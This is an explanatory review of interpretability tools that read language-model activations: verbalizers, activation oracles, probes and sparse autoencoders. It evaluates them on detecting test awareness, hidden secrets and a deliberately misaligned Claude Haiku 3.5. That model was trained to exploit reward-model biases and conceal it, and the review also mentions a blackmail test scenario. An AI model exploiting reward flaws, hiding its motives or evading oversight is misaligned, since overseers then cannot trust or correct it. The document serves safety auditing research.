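A successful edit seems to confirm the original description. If replacing a rabbit plan with a mouse plan changes the rhyme, the activation presumably contained a rabbit plan. Without the edit, the model wrote "rabbit", and the edit worked when made before the model had written any of the second line. In Haiku 3.5, replacing one activation was enough to change the rhyme, which suggests that the plan was stored in that activation.

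Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description might change the poem's rhyme even if the original description were false. The reconstructor converts text into activations, so the difference between the two versions may give a direction that pushes any poem towards mice. This is a causal version of the argument that a text can identify an activation without describing it. The unedited rhyme is also weak evidence for the description, because anyone who reads "carrot" and "grab it" could guess "rabbit".

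One way to separate these readings would be to use a poem with no rabbit plan. A researcher could write a false description of one, edit it to mention a mouse, and add the resulting direction at the same strength. If "mouse" became just as common, the edit's success would be little evidence that the original description was true. It would be much better evidence if the edit worked only where the verbalizer had found a rabbit plan.

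The second reading seems safer for now. The experiments show that the reconstructor gives at least some words their ordinary meaning, and that the resulting directions can change the model's behavior in the expected way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the similarly modest claim that, in the poem, descriptions are causally related to outputs in roughly the way dictionary features sometimes are.

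### Changing whether a model suspects a test

The experiments on evaluation awareness work in the opposite direction. The researchers change how likely the model should be to think it is being tested, then check whether the descriptions mention a test more or less often. They compare tests with ordinary use, rewrite test prompts to look more realistic, and steer the model by adding or subtracting a direction associated with being tested.

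All three had the expected effect overall, but some of the differences after realism edits were within noise. The comparison with ordinary use included conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around safeguards. These are a useful control because they resemble safety tests on the surface. The grader that looked for mentions of a test agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

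The researchers built the steering directions by recording activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracting those on a similar prompt without the statement. They added the result at every layer at a strength of 0.1, meaning a tenth of the typical activation length in the middle layer. They had previously found that this strength usually kept the model's output coherent. On all six tests, adding the directions increased mentions of being tested and subtracting them reduced those mentions, even on science and general-knowledge questions where the model had never voiced a suspicion.

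These results support the claim that the descriptions track something related to being tested, but it is less clear that they track a belief. When researchers add a direction for being tested, the verbalizer receives an activation containing that direction, so its description might mention testing whether or not the target model draws any conclusion from the direction. Realism edits have a similar weakness. One turned a chemistry question with four lettered options into a casual message that began with "Hey", so the descriptions could have been responding to the exam format. The grader's instructions were meant to exclude descriptions that mentioned only the format, but the verbalizer could still infer a test from the format when the target model had not.

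The steering result is more convincing where steering reduced mentions that were already there. In three safety tests, stronger subtraction steadily lowered both the suspicion in the verbalizer's descriptions and the explicit suspicion in the model's own output. Because these measures come from different sources, their agreement is harder to explain as a verbalizer error.

In the blackmail scenario, a description suggested that Opus saw the situation as constructed to manipulate it, and the model did not resort to blackmail. To show that it refrained because of this suspicion, researchers would still have to suppress the suspicion and see whether the model's choice changed. As a control, they would repeat the test with random directions of the same strength.

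## Free text, probes and dictionaries on the same tasks

A description can pass a causal test and still be unnecessary, because a probe, a dictionary or a careful reading of the input might provide the same information with less effort. Researchers have to give several methods the same task to find out what free text adds.

### Activation oracles

A natural language autoencoder writes a general description, which may not cover what an auditor wants to know. An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?", and writes an answer.

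Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt built a dataset of such questions, LatentQA, from conversations whose instructions determine the answers. In one example, a user tells a model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and must describe how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer, based on the instruction, is that the assistant presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

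Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the term "activation oracle", added yes-or-no questions and had the oracle predict the tokens just before or after an activation. Denamganaï describes how this oracle takes in an activation *h*. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and *r* is the oracle's own vector at that token after its second layer. The oracle replaces *r* with

*r* + ‖*r*‖ *h*/‖*h*‖.

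The added vector has the direction of *h* and the length of *r*, so the oracle receives only the activation's direction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 into oracles by fine-tuning them on LatentQA data. These did better than an oracle trained on that data alone. But oracles that were first trained to reproduce the last 1 to 50 tokens before an activation were often just as good, and took less compute to train.

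Both kinds of oracle had problems. Simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by as much as 10%. When the researchers asked one oracle about a response on electronic locks, it produced a false explanation about memorable brand names. They found such errors harder to spot than a verbalizer's, because an oracle can base a plausible answer on the question. The oracles' narrow training data probably made both problems worse.

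Huang and colleagues, at the research group Transluce, combined free text with a learned vocabulary. Their method passes the activation through a list of concepts, only a few of which can be active at once, before a language model answers the question. This ties each answer to the active concepts. As with any dictionary, the drawback is that the language model can't use information in the activation that the concepts don't capture.

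### What the text alone reveals

A text-only baseline is a model that answers the same question from the passage, without any activations. Evaluations need this baseline because a describer can be right for reasons that have little to do with the model under study. The describer may recover enough of the passage from the activation to work out the answer itself, or it may use its own general knowledge. In either case, an auditor who already has the passage learns nothing new.

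*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found in tests with Llama 3 that a model that read only the text matched or beat methods that read activations on a set of tasks earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. High scores on those tasks therefore don't show that a method reveals anything about the model beyond its input. Fixed vocabularies need a text-only baseline too, since counting words did almost as well as a probe in AxBench.

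The paper also describes a stricter control, in which a separate model reconstructs the passage from the activation and a language model answers the question from that reconstruction. If this control does as well as the verbalizer, the verbalizer could have answered from the passage alone. The control is fairer than a baseline that sees the whole passage, because the language model can use only the information that the activation retains.

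Denamganaï proves that, for any fact the conversation settles, a reader with the full conversation has at least as much information about that fact as a reader with the description. The model computes the activation from the conversation, and the verbalizer writes the description from the activation. Each step can lose information about the fact but can't add any.

In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions helped Qwen3-8B, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. A text-only baseline should therefore use the strongest model available as its reader. With a weak reader, a description may seem to reveal something hidden when it only states what a stronger reader could have inferred from the text.

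### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

A harder task is to predict what a model would have done if the prompt had been different. *Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE, a pipeline that builds such tasks from real conversations:

1. Sample 30 responses from the target model to each prompt.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag any unexpected behavior.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, sample new responses to each version and measure how often the behavior occurs.
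4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent had chosen to test each edit.

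A predictor model then read the original transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. It could not edit the prompt or change activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the AUC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

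| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and both autoencoders made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target. Varying the number of calls and tokens never raised Opus's AUC by more than 0.004. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings, without success.

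The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that changed and the behavior, but almost never linked them. They explicitly stated the causal relationship for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But the predictor could already get nearly all of that information from the transcript, and adding the clues raised its AUC by only 0.001.

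The descriptions changed the answer of the predictor, Opus, on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In some cases, Opus seems to have treated the absence of a stated cause as evidence that there was no cause.

One misleading description was plausible. Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of another tool. With the transcript alone, the predictor identified that setting as the only place the name appeared and estimated a 0.56 probability that changing it would matter. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so with them the predictor lowered its estimate to 0.32 and predicted that the change would make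 no difference.

In another case, the predictor used the descriptions to correct a wrong guess. Gemma had wrongly explained a snippet of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The predictor first guessed from the transcript that the surrounding code had caused the error. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimization but nothing specific to decompiled code, which suggested that Gemma had memorized the association. The predictor then correctly judged that Gemma would make the same mistake with the snippet alone.

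CHIVE covers only behaviors that a prompt edit can explain, whereas auditors most need these tools for questions that no edit can settle. It also doesn't show whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to report it. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that activation-based methods can still show which internal representations carry the effect of an edit. Finding those representations is a different task from predicting whether an edit will have an effect, so the two results are compatible.

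CHIVE also tested whether models have privileged information about themselves, by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behavior and on each other's. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behavior as well as the target did. This result doesn't support the idea that a copy of the target model has a special advantage in explaining it, though the experiment tested self-prediction rather than descriptions of activations.

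### A probe against free text

Denamganaï compared how well a probe and free text reveal whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. The correct label came from running the model again without the hint. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, a linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activation. The natural language autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a judge who read them could learn little about its influence.

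Bazzani and Mossing suggested that descriptions fail on such questions because activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe shows that activations can contain at least some of this information even when the descriptions leave it out. But the comparison favors the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of this exact question, while the verbalizer produced its descriptions without any information about what they would be judged on.

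Denamganaï also gave an activation oracle the test in which a judge must tell a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. The oracle received one general request and did not see the accounts. The judge scored 19% with the oracle's answers, compared with 12% and about 25% with the natural language autoencoders of the two models. The judge scored at most 7% with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier activation and lists the most likely tokens. Free text thus conveyed more than a list of tokens, but far less than the conversation itself.

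### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Free text has done better at revealing something a model was trained to hide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this.

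The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the experiment, use a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. To win, it had to show that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just find chocolate in the recipes. The researchers trained both autoencoders on the same layer, using general data that did not include the fictional study.

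Anthropic reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none that clearly represented exploiting a reward model's biases.

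The natural language autoencoder also helped auditors who could search all of the training data. But when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional study, a simple search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors they found. It mainly helped them connect a behavior they had already noticed to the underlying motive.

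A win rate of 12 to 15% is low, but the comparison shows an advantage in coverage. Earlier auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the fictional documents, so a dictionary can represent the motive if its training data cover it, but in a real audit, the auditors may not know which data to include.

However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the fictional study and might have mentioned it whatever the activation contained. Verbalizers trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and earlier work also found no features for reward-model bias in later layers. This agreement suggests that the activation mattered. A more direct control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and count how often it still mentioned reward models.

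Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They applied released verbalizers, trained on the original models, to versions fine-tuned to hide a secret word. For each token, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference.

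The method recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, where the text is the same in every conversation. Neither that text nor the verbalizer's training could have revealed a particular model's secret word, so these results are good evidence that the verbalizer was reading the activations.

They also tested whether a verbalizer can describe a vector made by adding and subtracting activations, using analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether the description contained "queen". Across four models, 80 to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word when the activations came from the words themselves, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

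Free text was less successful at detecting emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. It did better than a baseline that used only the models' outputs but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

These results probably differ from CHIVE's because the tasks involve different kinds of information. As *Would this change your answer?* points out, narrow fine-tuning often leaves a concept in the activations that has no connection to the prompt. An auditor can find it by looking for what seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary behavior is usually in the prompt, so the auditor needs to know how that cause led to the response. The descriptions rarely explain this.

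### Agreement with dictionary features

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked descriptions with a sparse autoencoder, testing whether the active dictionary features supported the descriptions' claims. They found strong agreement overall, but had trouble measuring it because the claims were often more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history would support a description that names the wrong Korean king, so this kind of agreement can confirm a description's theme but not its details.

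A dictionary is more useful for testing a specific explanation. In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. The researchers then traced how dictionary features influenced the response and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91, active on the original problem, had more influence than a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output.

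This supports the explanation, but the descriptions may not have been needed to find it. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers described this behavior and three others from the same work to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without giving the causes. Both models' first guess at the cause of the arithmetic case was correct in all ten attempts. For each of the four behaviors, the cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the summaries knew the causes, which could have made guessing easier. Even so, hypothesis generation needs a text-only baseline as much as question answering does.

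### Five ways to compare the methods

No study has compared all four methods on every measure. In the table, "no direct evidence" means that none of the experiments covered so far made that measurement.

| | Natural language autoencoder | Activation oracle | Probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | broad, but varies by layer and token | whatever someone asks, within the limits of its training | one chosen concept | the concepts in its dictionary |
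| Precision | better on themes than on details | confident errors, but no measured rate | measurable on labelled data | depends heavily on the feature's label |
| Faithfulness | some edits change behavior as expected | no direct evidence | can detect information the model doesn't use | some features steer the model and others don't |
| Calibration | no direct evidence | no direct evidence | gives a probability, but no direct evidence that it is calibrated | no direct evidence |
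| Cost of reading one activation | about 500 generated tokens | one generated answer per question | one weighted sum | one pass through a small network |

A method is calibrated if the claims it assigns a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. Descriptions rarely come with probabilities. Researchers can count how often a claim appears, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this count is not a probability. If descriptions mention a test in 20% of transcripts, it doesn't follow that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. Repeated claims are more likely to be true, but no one has converted the number of repetitions into a reliable probability.

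Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to write free-text descriptions of every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions needed by averaging the activations of neighboring tokens and describing the average. Averaging over more tokens made it harder to recover a secret word, which appeared mostly in descriptions from the start of the assistant's turn. But it made an invented result easier to detect, as long as all the averaged tokens came from the invented passage. To choose how many tokens to average, an auditor would therefore need some idea of how widely the relevant information is spread.

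For a known question with labelled examples, a probe is usually the better choice because it takes little compute and has a measurable error rate. Free text is more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. If a description suggests something unexpected, they can then train a probe or run a causal test to check it with less compute or stronger evidence.

### Monitoring models through their activations

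Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to audit models before release. Its researchers try to confirm findings with other methods before fully trusting them, because the descriptions can be wrong. The company considers the autoencoders to need too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training.

Even so, monitors that read activations may be increasingly necessary. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will become less informative, making it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6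 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write out less of their reasoning, methods that read activations will add more to what a reader can learn from the transcript.
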